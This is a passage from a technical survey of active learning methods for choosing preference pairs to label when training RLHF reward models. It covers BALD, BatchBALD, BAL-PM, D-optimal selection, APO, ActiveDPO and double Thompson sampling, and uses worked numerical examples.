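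Dwaracherla and colleagues describe the test only as a sanity check, and it is a lenient one. A single model treats all labels as independent, so it is bound to do badly wherever they are not. They also used joint loss to choose the learning rates of both models. They did not compare their method with a fully fine-tuned ensemble like Gleave and Irving's, which would have shown whether small networks give better estimates. The large label savings that they and Asghari and colleagues later reported are indirect evidence that the estimates were good enough to use. Those experiments also differed from Gleave and Irving's in their raters, candidates and measures of success.

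### Measurements from 2026

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating reward uncertainty under the same conditions. The first is an ensemble of 20 small networks on a frozen language model. The second is an ensemble of eight adapters, which are compact sets of trainable changes to the language model's layers. The third, dropout, fine-tunes one model and randomly switches off some of its final features to vary the predictions. The fourth is a single linear output layer with a formula for the uncertainty of its weights. A prediction counts as confident in the study if the plausible ranges of the two responses' rewards do not overlap. The study's main score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident errors.

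No method was best throughout, and the choice of method mattered less than the model's size and starting point. The two methods that rely on frozen features did much better when the language model had already been trained as a reward model. On a general-purpose model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can change the features. This fits the limit that shared features impose. Returns diminished as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. For two of the ten language models, the small networks did best without the penalty that ties them to their starting parameters.

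These results complicate the case for using small networks to save labels. The networks worked best with reward-trained models, which had already learned from about 26 million preference pairs, roughly 280 times the size of Gleave and Irving's pool. A developer who can start from such a model may get good uncertainty estimates with little extra effort. But if the developer's raters want something quite different, for instance in a specialized field, the model's features may not capture what matters to them.

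Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, used numerical ratings of single responses instead of preference pairs. They ranked the test responses by each method's estimated uncertainty and measured the reward model's error on the more certain half. The baseline was an ordinary reward model's error on a random half. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the mean squared error was 1.48 for the baseline and 0.47 for an ensemble. On two other datasets, the ensemble's error was 29% and 36% lower than the baseline's.

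Most of this drop in error came from picking out responses with similar ratings, which are easier to predict. Pan and colleagues also report the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain, and on UltraFeedback it rose only from 56% to 63%. Together with the drop in error, this implies that the ratings in the ensemble's more certain half had a variance of about 1.3, against 3.4 in a random half. Averaging several models can also reduce error even if their disagreement carries no information. The drop therefore doesn't show that disagreement tracks error far better than it did for Gleave and Irving.

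Pan and colleagues' own method beat the ensemble on all three datasets. It predicts a range for each rating and adjusts the range's width using held-out data. This suits their purpose of keeping reinforcement learning from relying on unreliable rewards. It could be a poor guide for choosing pairs to label, because a wide range may reflect aleatoric uncertainty, which more labels would not reduce. Neither Pan and colleagues nor *RewardUQ* used the estimates to select training labels, so their rankings of methods do not show which would save the most labels.

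## Adding prompt diversity to information gain

Even when an ensemble's uncertainty estimates are accurate, BALD can waste labels if a developer sends hundreds of pairs to raters at once, because it scores each pair as if it were the only one being labeled. Ensemble members that disagree about one pair usually disagree about its near-copies too, so the highest-scoring pairs tend to resemble each other. The first label in such a group resolves much of the disagreement, and the rest mostly provide the same information.

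Pair B from the earlier example consists of two news summaries, for which members 1 and 2 predict 10% and members 3 and 4 predict 90%. Suppose the pool also contains B′, whose prompt is the same article with a different headline, and the members make the same predictions for it. A third pair, E, answers a cooking question. Members 1 and 3 give its first response a 15% chance, and members 2 and 4 give it 85%. E's BALD score is therefore 0.39 bits, compared with 0.53 for B and B′.

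| Batch of two | Sum of BALD scores (bits) | Information from both labels together (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| B and B′ | 1.06 | 0.74 |
| B and E | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Choosing the two highest-scoring pairs gives the worse batch. Once B is labeled, a label for B′ adds only 0.21 bits, because both pairs test whether members 1 and 2 or members 3 and 4 are right. Pair E divides the members differently, so labeling B doesn't reduce the information E's label adds. This waste grows with batch size. The BALD scores of 320 copies of B add up to 170 bits, but their labels could together provide at most one bit, which is enough to identify which half of the ensemble is right.

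Near-copies are common in real data. Gleave and Irving, and later Melo and colleagues, used a pool of Reddit summaries with about 92,000 pairs but only about 14,000 distinct prompts, so the average post appears in between six and seven pairs.

### Scoring a whole batch

Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, replaced the sum of separate scores with the information that all the labels in a batch provide together:

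BatchBALD = H(y₁, …, y_b) − (1/K) Σᵢ Σⱼ h(pᵢⱼ)

Here b is the number of pairs in the batch, pᵢⱼ is member i's prediction for pair j, and H is the entropy of the joint distribution of the labels. This formula gives the right-hand column of the table. For a single pair, the formula reduces to BALD, and for a larger batch, its value never exceeds the sum of the pairs' BALD scores.

Finding the best batch would mean comparing every subset of the pool. BatchBALD instead starts with the highest-scoring pair and repeatedly adds whichever pair raises the joint score most. Adding a pair to a batch never raises the score more than adding it to a subset of that batch, so the batch BatchBALD selects is guaranteed to score at least 63% as high as the best one.

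Kirsch and colleagues tested the method on images. In one experiment, they tripled a set of handwritten digits by adding two copies of each image, with a little noise to make the copies differ. In batches of ten, BALD did worse than random selection, while BatchBALD could handle the copies. On the original digits, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy and BALD needed 250. On a harder set that included letters and had no added copies, BALD did no better than random selection even in batches of five, and BatchBALD did better than both.

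The joint entropy is hard to compute because it depends on the probability of every combination of labels, and a batch of 320 preference pairs has 2³²⁰ combinations. Kirsch and colleagues calculated the entropy exactly for roughly the first four images in a batch and then estimated it from 10,000 sampled combinations, but this is still slow. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, found that BatchBALD took more than eight hours to select 500 images from a pool of 10,000, compared with 0.2 seconds for taking the top BALD scores. Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov (2023), in *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning*, proposed an approximation for large batches that needs less computation.

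Small ensembles add a limit that faster computation would not remove. A batch of labels can at most identify which member is right, which is 2 bits of information for four members and 6.6 bits for a hundred. In a batch of several hundred pairs, the joint score gets close to that limit early, so the remaining choices depend on tiny differences in score.

BatchBALD has had one substantial trial on preference pairs. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) compared eight selection rules using simulated raters, three language models and batches of 125 to 1,000 pairs. BatchBALD did worse than D-optimal selection, a method from classical statistics that spreads labels across the reward model's features. Smaller batches improved D-optimal selection but had no clear effect on the other rules, including BatchBALD, which suggests that redundancy within batches was not BatchBALD's main problem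 here. Shen and colleagues suspect that its uncertainty estimates were less stable because they cover every layer of the reward model instead of only the last.

### Adding randomness to the scores

A remedy that needs much less computation is to draw the batch at random while favoring high scores. Kirsch and colleagues (2021) base this approach on the observation that scores go out of date as labels arrive. On handwritten digits, they found that the correlation between current and later scores fell with each added label, especially among the most informative images.

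They therefore treat today's scores as noisy forecasts of later ones and add random noise before picking the top of the list. They proposed three versions:

- SoftmaxBALD adds noise to the score itself, so the chance of selection grows exponentially with the score.
- PowerBALD adds noise to the logarithm of the score, which makes the chance proportional to the score raised to some power. A pair with a score of zero is never picked.
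- SoftrankBALD uses only the pair's position in the ranking, which helps if the order is more reliable than the scores.

A setting controls the amount of noise. With no noise, the method picks the top-scoring examples as before, and with a great deal it picks at random. Adding noise takes negligible extra computation. On a set of handwritten digits that repeated each image four times, PowerBALD in batches of ten almost matched BatchBALD in batches of five, and it did better after the researchers tuned the noise.

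However, the added noise doesn't account for similarity between pairs. If a pool contains six copies of B and one of E, PowerBALD with a power of one picks E first only 11% of the time. Most of the batch therefore still comes from a large cluster of similar pairs.

### How BAL-PM scores a pair

To deal with copies, Melo and colleagues' BAL-PM (Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling) adds a second term to BALD that gives higher scores to prompts unlike those already chosen.

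A frozen language model first turns each prompt, and each prompt with its response, into numerical features. Since the model never changes, it only needs to process the pool once. The ensemble's small networks take these features as input, and their predictions determine each unlabeled pair's BALD score.

The second term estimates how much a prompt would add to the entropy of the chosen prompts. Entropy here measures spread: it is high when the prompts are scattered widely through the feature space and low when they bunch together. Calculating it exactly would require knowing the distribution that the prompts come from, so BAL-PM estimates it from distances between neighbors. The combined score is

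score = BALD(x, y₁, y₂) + β [log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1) / d]

D(x) is the distance from prompt x to its k-th nearest neighbor among both labeled and unlabeled prompts, so it is large for an isolated prompt. The counter n(x) is the number of prompts already chosen within that distance, and d is the number of features. The digamma function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm. It rises by 1 when n(x) goes from 0 to 1, then by 1/2 and 1/3 at the next two steps, so the first neighbor chosen lowers a prompt's score the most.

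Using the whole pool to measure distances matters most at the start, when only a few hundred prompts are labeled. Nearly every candidate is then far from all the labeled prompts, so distances to those prompts alone would be a poor measure of which regions are crowded.

The weight β sets the balance between the two terms. With β at zero the score is plain BALD, and at very high values the ensemble's predictions hardly affect the score.

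BAL-PM fills a batch one pair at a time. After each pick, it adds one to the counter of every prompt whose neighborhood contains the chosen prompt. In the example, choosing B lowers the score of B′ but does not change E's, so E comes next if the penalty outweighs E's 0.14-bit disadvantage. The BALD scores stay fixed until the labels arrive and the ensemble trains again. Updating a counter takes far less computation than calculating a joint entropy, so BAL-PM can handle batches of hundreds.

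Because this shortcut bases the second term on prompts alone, two pairs with the same prompt count as repeats even if labeling them would teach the reward model completely different things. Conversely, ensemble members might disagree about whether raters like long answers, and that disagreement could appear under thousands of unrelated prompts. BatchBALD would treat those pairs as repeats, but BAL-PM would not. A term that rewards isolated prompts will also favor garbled or off-topic ones, which matters less in a curated pool than in raw user traffic.

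### Results on human labels

Melo and colleagues ran BAL-PM on the Reddit pool for 75 rounds of 320 pairs each, which used 24,000 labels and covered about a quarter of the pool. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds. They measured the average log-likelihood of human choices in a test set, which is the log-loss with its sign reversed.

BAL-PM matched the performance of random selection with 33% fewer labels on Reddit posts and 68% fewer on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The news figure measures transfer, since all the training labels were for Reddit summaries. It may be high partly because extra Reddit labels improve predictions about news only slowly, so a small lead in performance corresponds to a large saving in labels.

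Plain BALD did not beat random selection in the same tests. Its first batch was full of duplicates, as the example with B and B′ would suggest. BAL-PM also outperformed the three randomized versions of BALD.

The percentages exclude validation labels. To decide when to stop training, Melo and colleagues used a validation set of 33,083 labeled pairs, while no method selected more than 24,000 pairs for training. Both BAL-PM and random selection used the validation set, so it doesn't bias the comparison, but a developer starting from nothing would need validation labels too. If random selection needed 24,000 training labels and BAL-PM needed 16,000, including the validation set would cut the saving from 33% to 14%. A smaller validation set would probably be enough, so the actual saving would fall between those figures.

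A more serious gap is the lack of a baseline that picks prompts at random and labels one pair for each. Ordinary random selection often picks the same prompt more than once. If the pool's pairs were spread evenly over its prompts, 14,000 random draws would cover only about 9,300 distinct prompts. A rule that never repeated a prompt would need 34% fewer labels to cover the same number. On the same assumption, the saving would be 14% when random selection has used 5,000 labels and 50% when it has used 24,000. The number of distinct prompts is not all that matters, and the 34% is close to the reported 33% partly by luck. Still, avoiding repeats could account for a good part of the result without an ensemble.

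### Diversity or information gain

In ablations, Melo and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the score and found that both terms helped. Removing the entropy term reduces BAL-PM to plain BALD and eliminates the label saving. Selecting by prompt entropy alone also did worse than the full method. Diversity was therefore essential in this pool, and adding information gain improved the result further.

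Another ablation, replacing BALD with total uncertainty, which includes the aleatoric part, also made results worse. Evidence from outside preference learning is mixed. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) used images for which the researchers could calculate the exact epistemic uncertainty. Selecting by it produced 1.6 times the accuracy gain of selecting by total entropy, and reached the same intermediate performance with 47.8% fewer labels. *probly* (2026), which had to estimate uncertainty as any developer would, found that total uncertainty consistently beat epistemic uncertainty on tabular data, and that most methods failed to beat random selection with an ordinary model.

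The two results are compatible if epistemic uncertainty is the better guide in principle but hard to estimate. In that case, BAL-PM's ablation suggests that its small networks on frozen features estimated this uncertainty well enough to be useful, at least for summaries.

### Does redundancy explain the earlier failure?

Melo and colleagues attribute the failure of earlier attempts to redundancy, and describe the score that Gleave and Irving tested as BALD. But Gleave and Irving report using the variance of the ensemble members' predicted probabilities. The two scores rank pairs almost identically when the average prediction is near one half, so the misnaming probably matters little for the result.

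Other differences matter more. Gleave and Irving chose each pair from 16 random candidates, whereas plain BALD in the later study took the top 320 from the entire pool. Sixteen random pairs will rarely include two with the same prompt, and an average prompt would have been a candidate only about five times over the whole run. A few posts therefore could not have filled their training set the way duplicates filled BALD's first batch. Different prompts that raise the same question could still have made some labels redundant, but redundancy is a weaker explanation for their result than for plain BALD's. They also measured accuracy rather than log-likelihood. A method could improve log-likelihood by making the reward model better calibrated, without changing which responses it prefers.

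### Later work

No one appears to have independently replicated BAL-PM. Shen and colleagues did not include it among the eight rules they compared. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) tested newer rules on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, in batches of 50, but also did not include BAL-PM. The 33% and 68% figures therefore come from one research group and one pool of summaries.

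Later papers have used BAL-PM's ideas more than its exact method. *ActiveDPO* (2025) builds diversity into the uncertainty score. It describes each pair by the direction in which a label would change the model's parameters, and lowers the score of pairs whose directions resemble those already selected. This direction depends on the responses as well as the prompt, so the method could catch some of the repeats that BAL-PM misses. Melikidze and colleagues drew on BAL-PM, among other work, for their uncertainty-aware reward model, but their selection rules choose between responses to a given prompt, so they don't need a term for prompt diversity.

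The same is true of the experiments by Dwaracherla and colleagues, who drew prompts at random and selected only which two responses to compare. Each prompt contributed one pair, so none could dominate a batch. Ensemble variance may have worked better there than in fixed pools partly because the random prompts already provided the diversity that BAL-PM has to add.

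## Scores from optimal experimental design

Statisticians planning experiments have long used a simpler measure of the overlap between two observations than BatchBALD uses. This measure needs no ensemble, but it assumes the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, as when a developer trains a linear output layer on a frozen language model.

### The information in one comparison

The reward is r(x, y) = φ(x, y)·θ, where φ(x, y) is the response's feature vector and θ is the vector of weights. Let z be the first response's features minus the second's. The first response's reward is then higher by z·θ, and people prefer it with probability p = σ(z·θ).

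A label is informative if it pulls strongly on the weights. The slope of the log-loss with respect to the lead has size 1 − p if the rater picks the first response and p if the rater picks the second. Averaging the squared slope over the two outcomes gives

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

A change in the weights changes the lead in proportion to z, so the slope with respect to the weights is z times as large. This gives the Fisher information of the comparison:

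Fisher information = p(1 − p) z zᵀ

The outer product z zᵀ is a square table containing the product of each entry of z with every entry of z. The total information is the sum of these tables over all labeled pairs. With enough labels, the inverse of this sum approximates the covariance of the errors in the estimated weights, so more information means smaller errors.

Suppose there are two features, accuracy and detail, each with a weight of 1. The last column of this table adds up the information about the two weights.

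| Pair | Difference in accuracy | Difference in detail | Lead | p | p(1 − p) | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 3 | 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| G | 3 | −3 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 4.5 |
| H | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.005 |

In pair F, one response is better in both respects, and nearly every rater will pick it. Shen and colleagues compare such a pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner. The responses in pair H are almost identical, so the rater's choice reveals very little about either weight. Pair G has one accurate but terse response and one detailed but less accurate response, so its label shows how raters trade accuracy against detail. G provides about 100 times as much information as F and 900 times as much as H. Uncertainty sampling would score G and H equally.

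The best pairs are therefore near-ties between very different responses. These are only possible if the responses differ in at least two features, because a bigger difference in a single feature always means a bigger lead. With only one feature, the information peaks at a lead of 2.4 points, where the better response wins 92% of the time.

Information rises with p(1 − p), which the earlier variance formula counts as aleatoric uncertainty. Labels are noisiest when p is 50%, but the logistic curve is also steepest there, so a small change in the weights shifts the probability of each choice most. Even the necklace pair can therefore show how raters value detail, although each further label of that kind adds less information.

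### Determinants and widest intervals

D-optimal selection picks the pairs that maximize the determinant of the total information. When no label mixes the two features, the determinant is the product of the information about each weight. Suppose the labels so far have provided 9 units of information about accuracy and 1 unit about detail, for a determinant of 9. One more unit about accuracy would raise it to 10, while one more unit about detail would raise it to 18. D-optimal selection therefore favors features that earlier labels gave little information about. Geometrically, the plausible weights form an ellipsoid, and D-optimal selection minimizes its volume.

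Adding one pair multiplies the determinant by 1 + p(1 − p)s², where s² is the variance of the pair's estimated lead. When s is small, the variance of the predicted probability is about p²(1 − p)²s², so the earlier approximation gives a BALD score of about p(1 − p)s²/2, which ranks pairs in the same order as the determinant. Under a linear reward with normally distributed errors, D-optimal selection is therefore close to BALD computed without an ensemble.

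G-optimal design instead makes the least certain prediction as certain as possible. The usual shortcut is to label the pair whose lead has the widest confidence interval (the largest s). Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that D-optimal and G-optimal design lead to the same ideal mix of observations for ordinary linear regression. For preference pairs, the shortcut can differ from D-optimal selection because it doesn't account for how predictable the candidate's own label is. If earlier labels have been equally informative about accuracy and detail, pairs F and G have equally wide intervals, but D-optimal selection gives G a much higher score.

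### A case where random prompts fail

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) use the widest-interval rule in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*. Their method, APO, selects the prompt and both responses. They also prove that labeling random prompts can leave a reward model with an error that does not shrink.

In this construction, all prompts but one have response pairs that differ only in the first feature. For the odd prompt, the better response is worse on the first feature but better on the second by enough to outweigh this. With 10,000 prompts, 100 random draws miss the odd one 99% of the time. The labels then provide no evidence about the second feature, so the reward model picks the wrong response for the odd prompt. The widest-interval rule avoids this mistake because the odd prompt has the widest interval after one ordinary prompt is labeled.

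However, Das and colleagues measure performance by the worst prompt. The reward model in their example still picks the right response for the other 9,999 prompts, so its average accuracy barely falls. The proof shows a risk for rare prompts, but it gives little reason to expect random selection to do badly on the average measures that most experiments use.

For APO, Das and colleagues prove that the error on the worst prompt falls as 1/√T after T labels, so halving the error takes four times as many labels. The 2025 edition of *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* adds a lower bound that shrinks at the same rate for one family of problems. APO's bound contains a factor of √κ, where κ is the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)). Pair F alone would make κ about 400 and the bound 20 times as large. In the example with the odd prompt, κ is at least as large as the number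 of prompts, so √(κ/T) stays above 1 until the labels outnumber the prompts. The bound is therefore too loose to show the rule's advantage in that example.

Das and colleagues report saving at least 87.5% of labels in an experiment with movie reviews. GPT-2 wrote continuations, and a sentiment classifier supplied labels that favored the more positive one. With 250 labels from a pool of 5,000, APO's reward model was more accurate than one trained on 2,000 random labels. But the only preference to learn was for positive sentiment. Surprisingly, 2,000 random labels were not enough for that, and the training settings may have mattered as much as the choice of pairs.

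Das and colleagues also trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. With 2,000 labels for each method, APO's responses beat those from random selection 60% of the time, as judged by another reward model. They built the training set so that they expected random selection to struggle on it. Pairs whose two responses scored less than one point apart made up 56% of the set, compared with 43% of the data it was drawn from.

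These experiments used a simplified APO that leaves p(1 − p) out of the information matrix. It also picks the top-scoring pairs for each batch without updating the scores between picks, so near-duplicates can fill a batch, as they did with plain BALD.

### Eight rules on the same candidates

Shen and colleagues compared eight rules using Gemma models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, LLaMA3-8B, and Anthropic's separate sets of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. Each training prompt had ten responses. The candidates in each round were 20,000 pairs based on 500 random prompts. Existing reward models served as simulated raters.

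Two of the eight rules were forms of D-optimal selection, one of which also counted the information from earlier rounds. A third rule maximized the determinant of the feature differences without p(1 − p). *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) uses a similar method to choose lists of items for people to rank. Coreset selection was meant to find a small set of pairs that would train nearly the same model as the full set. The remaining rules were uncertainty sampling, the largest predicted reward gap, BatchBALD and random selection.

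Both forms of D-optimal selection did best across the two datasets and three models, and their results varied less between runs. Shen and colleagues tested how well each reward model ranked 500 responses to a prompt and how good its top choice was. They show the results as learning curves and do not give a percentage of labels saved compared with random selection.

The comparison suggests that the features and the predicted probabilities are both useful in the score. D-optimal selection beat the rule that uses only feature differences, and it also beat uncertainty sampling, which uses only predicted probabilities.

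Shen and colleagues avoid searching over whole batches by scoring each pair on how much a small change in its weight would change the determinant for the whole candidate set. A pair in a crowded region scores low because its neighbors provide much of the same information. But two near-copies in an otherwise empty region can both score high, which may be one reason smaller batches worked better.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

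Shen and colleagues also let the rules pair responses to different prompts. This improved learning in most cases for every rule, and uncertainty sampling gained the most. Fisher information may explain why uncertainty sampling benefited. Two responses to the same prompt often have similar features, so a near-tie between them may resemble pair H. A near-tie between responses to different prompts is more likely to resemble pair G, so uncertainty sampling gets large feature differences without selecting for them.

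A simulated rater can compare answers to different prompts because it scores every response. A person may find it hard to decide whether a good recipe is better than a good apology letter, and Shen and colleagues did not test human raters on such pairs. Standard DPO cannot use labels for these pairs because its reward includes an unknown term for each prompt, which cancels only when both responses answer the same prompt.

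### The argument for labeling near-ties

A reward model that only has to predict which response raters prefer does not need an accurate estimate of every lead. Zhao and Jun therefore argue that the position of a lead's confidence interval matters as well as its width. If the whole interval lies above zero, the first response is almost certainly better, however uncertain the size of its lead, so a label is more useful when the interval includes zero.

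Their rule selects the pair with the largest value of

half-width of the interval − |estimated lead|

When the interval includes zero, this is how much the interval would have to shrink on each side to exclude zero. Three pairs show how the rule differs from earlier ones.

| Pair | Estimated lead | Half-width | Interval | Half-width − \|lead\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 3 | 2.2 | 0.8 to 5.2 | −0.8 |
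| K | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 |
| L | 1 | 2 | −1 to 3 | 1 |

The widest-interval rule selects J, although the better response is already clear. Uncertainty sampling selects K, which is closest to a tie but already has a fairly precise estimate. Zhao and Jun's rule selects L.

They also construct an example in which their rule needs far fewer labels. Each of the d pairs depends on its own feature, so a label for one gives no information about the others. All the leads are 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. An interval's half-width shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t labels, so establishing which response is better takes about 1/lead² labels. The widest-interval rule spreads its labels almost evenly, so it keeps labeling the easy pairs until it has settled the hard one, which takes about d/ε² labels in total. Zhao and Jun's rule stops labeling each pair once its interval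 excludes zero, and needs about d + 1/ε² labels. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the widest-interval rule needs 10,000 labels and Zhao and Jun's needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

This saving depends on having to get every pair right. With a lead of 0.1 points, raters prefer the better response only 52.5% of the time, so a developer loses little by choosing the other one. If the near-tie didn't matter, both rules would need only about 100 labels. The proof also assumes that no pair is exactly tied, since no number of labels could establish a winner. Real pairs can come close to a tie, as the necklace pair shows. Near-ties can be mostly noise, which is part of the argument for the opposite advice, to label pairs with large predicted gaps.

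Zhao and Jun prove their main guarantee for a more elaborate algorithm, which works in rounds and then has all its chosen pairs labeled a second time. The second labeling is necessary because the confidence intervals are valid only if the choice of pairs did not depend on the labels. The algorithm also has a warm-up phase whose length makes the guarantee impractical. For one of their test problems, with 100 artificial pairs and 15 features, the formula requires more than three million warm-up labels, while the version they ran used 75.

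That version beat all five baselines on the artificial pairs with about 10,000 labels and with 20,000, or 200 per pair. Uncertainty sampling did far worse than the other methods. Apart from their small leads, the 40 hardest pairs all shared one direction in the feature space. Uncertainty sampling used most of its labels on these pairs and left the intervals wide for many easy pairs, which shows the risk of choosing near-ties without checking what earlier labels have covered.

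### Tests on Anthropic's human labels

Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on human choices from Anthropic's dataset, using a linear output layer on a frozen Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. They labeled pairs in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 runs with different splits of the data. They compared it with random selection, uncertainty sampling, APO, D-optimal selection and selective sampling, which goes through the pairs in random order and labels those whose interval extends below a threshold.

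The new rule led to more accurate predictions of held-out human choices than all five. D-optimal selection did well early and then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and eventually came close to the new rule. This makes sense because early on, the reward model has little data on most features and its predicted leads are unreliable, so it is most useful to label pairs that cover the features. Later, its predictions are good enough to identify the pairs that are still in doubt. The formula shifts between these goals automatically, because the half-widths shrink as labels accumulate and the estimated leads count for more.

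For a test closer to practical use, Zhao and Jun generated eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts and used the reward models to pick the best. Two larger reward models judged the picks. The new rule averaged higher than every baseline at all three labeling budgets, but some of the confidence intervals included zero. The gains were largest over selective sampling and smaller over D-optimal selection. Zhao and Jun report these gains as a percentage of each baseline's improvement over picking a response at random, so the figures don't measure label savings.

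### Versions for DPO

With DPO, the language model itself supplies the reward, so there is no separate linear layer. *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) approximates the DPO objective as linear at the network's last layer to apply D-optimal design.

*ActiveDPO* uses more of the network by replacing the feature difference in the widest-interval rule with a difference in gradients, which is the direction in which a label would change the model's parameters. To save memory, it computes gradients only for a compact adapter and compresses them to 8,192 numbers. It also scales every gradient to the same length so that response length does not determine which pairs it picks. Unlike simplified APO, it updates the information matrix after each pick within a batch. But it also leaves out p(1 − p), so it does not favor near-ties.

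The experiments used Gemma-2B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries and long-form question answering. In each round, the methods chose 50 of 3,000 new pairs. The same reward model labeled the pairs and scored the final responses. ActiveDPO achieved higher average rewards than random selection, APO and a rule based partly on predicted reward gaps, but the paper presents these results as curves and reports no label saving. In one setting, the methods' rewards had nearly converged by the last round. *ActiveDPO* attributes this to model size, arguing that selection makes less difference in larger models, and predicts that it will also make less difference when the data is very noisy. This is discouraging for developers, because their models are usually much larger than 7 billion parameters and their raters often disagree.

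Another of its experiments suggests that pairs chosen to suit the current model may be a poor choice for later models. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two separate sets of examples and then trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. The dataset that worked best for one version was the worst for the other.

Even gradient-based uncertainty gives reward errors equal weight whether or not they affect what the trained model writes. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) weight the uncertainty in each direction by how strongly that direction affects the model's output probabilities. They prove upper and lower bounds on the final model's shortfall, both of which depend on this weighted uncertainty divided by the number of labels. Their method chooses all the pairs before any labels arrive, which suits developers who send raters one large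 batch.

On artificial data with 12 features, Han and colleagues' method had a shortfall 58% to 61% smaller than that of a one-batch version of ActiveDPO, and 4% to 44% smaller than that of the method from *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*. If the shortfall falls in proportion to 1/n, as in the bounds, the 58% to 61% reduction is equivalent to saving about the same share of labels. However, that saving is relative to another selective method, and the artificial data satisfy the theory's assumptions exactly. Han and colleagues also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on half of Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs, and then on 60%. In both cases, GPT-4.1 preferred its responses more often than those of a model trained on the same number of arbitrarily chosen pairs.

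### Whether fine-tuned models meet the assumptions

The guarantees for APO and for Zhao and Jun's algorithm assume that some set of weights on fixed features reproduces raters' choice probabilities exactly. Zhao and Jun froze their language model partly to keep the features fixed, but frozen features may not capture what raters care about. Ensembles of small networks have the same limitation, and they did much better in *RewardUQ* when the language model had already been trained as a reward model. A single set of weights also cannot represent raters who want different things.

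Fine-tuning also breaks the assumption that features are fixed. The information matrix might show that earlier labels have covered a feature such as detail thoroughly, but further training can change how the network represents detail, and the old matrix then no longer measures how well the labels cover it. Researchers can recompute the features after every round, as Shen and colleagues did for their small networks. This keeps the scores current, but proofs that assume fixed features no longer apply.

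*ActiveDPO* gives a guarantee for nonlinear rewards, but only for very wide, fully connected networks, whose gradients barely change during training. Language models are transformers, for which researchers have established only one of the two theoretical results that the proof needs. The proof also uses full gradients and a training objective with an extra penalty, whereas the experiments used compressed gradients and ordinary DPO. Han and colleagues allow for some nonlinear models but acknowledge that their conditions may hold only approximately for large language models.

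For fine-tuned models, then, these scores are rules of thumb that need experimental support. Shen and colleagues suspect that D-optimal selection works on the last layer because the reward is already nearly linear in a pretrained model's representations of responses. If so, this method should work less well for preferences that pretraining did not prepare the model to represent.

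## Double Thompson sampling and queries aimed at the best response

Most of the scores described so far are higher for labels that improve the estimated reward of any response, good or bad. But a developer who answers prompts with best-of-N only needs the reward model to rank the best of the N responses first, even if its estimates of how far behind the others are can be badly wrong. Double Thompson sampling therefore selects pairs in which each response has some chance of being the best.

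### The algorithm

Thompson sampling dates from 1933. A learner that has to choose among several options draws one hypothesis at random from those that still fit the data, and picks the option that would be best if the hypothesis were true. Each option's chance of being picked then equals its estimated chance of being the best. A preference pair needs two responses, so double Thompson sampling makes two draws. Dwaracherla and colleagues use the following version for each prompt:

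1. The language model writes N responses.
2. The algorithm draws an ensemble member at random. The response that this member scores highest becomes the first response of the pair.
3. It draws again from the full ensemble, and the new member's highest-scoring response becomes the second.
4. If the two responses are the same, it repeats the third step until they differ, for at most 30 tries.
5. If every try gives the same response, it picks the second one uniformly at random from the N responses.

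Without the fourth step, raters would often compare a response with itself. Resampling also gives a lot of weight to dissenting members. Suppose nine of ten members score response a highest and the tenth scores b highest. Two independent draws would produce the pair a and b only 18% of the time, but allowing up to 30 tries raises this to 96%. If all ten members agree on the top response, the rater compares it with an arbitrary one.

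### Three responses and two ensemble members

Suppose the language model has written responses a, b and c, and an ensemble with two members gives them these rewards.

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| b | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| c | −2.0 | 1.5 |

The members disagree most about c, by 3.5 points, but both rank it last. Their predictions for the three possible pairs are as follows.

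| Pair | First response wins (member 1) | First response wins (member 2) | Variance | BALD (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 55% | 45% | 0.0025 | 0.007 |
| a and c | 98% | 67% | 0.025 | 0.15 |
| b and c | 98% | 71% | 0.018 | 0.11 |

Ensemble variance and BALD both select a and c. Double Thompson sampling selects a and b, because a is member 1's top response and b is member 2's. It could select c only if 30 tries in a row drew the same member, and the probability of that is about one in a billion.

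A label comparing a and c provides about 20 times as much information about which member is right as a label comparing a and b. Under either member, a and b are only 0.2 points apart, so the rater's choice between them is close to a coin toss and reveals very little. With only two members, knowing which is right also settles whether a or b is best, so comparing a and c identifies the best response faster, even though c is not the best under either member.

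This shortcut no longer works if the members' disagreement about c is unrelated to their disagreement about a and b. Suppose there are four members, and each view of a and b occurs once with a low score for c and once with a high score. A label comparing a with c then mostly reveals how good c is. It provides only about a tenth as much information about whether a or b is better as comparing a and b directly.

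Early in training, the two-member case is probably closer to the truth. The reward model may not yet reflect broad preferences, such as how much raters value detail, and a label for almost any pair of very different responses can help it learn them. Later, more of the remaining disagreement should concern peculiarities of individual poor responses. Variance maximization should therefore do well at first and then fall behind.

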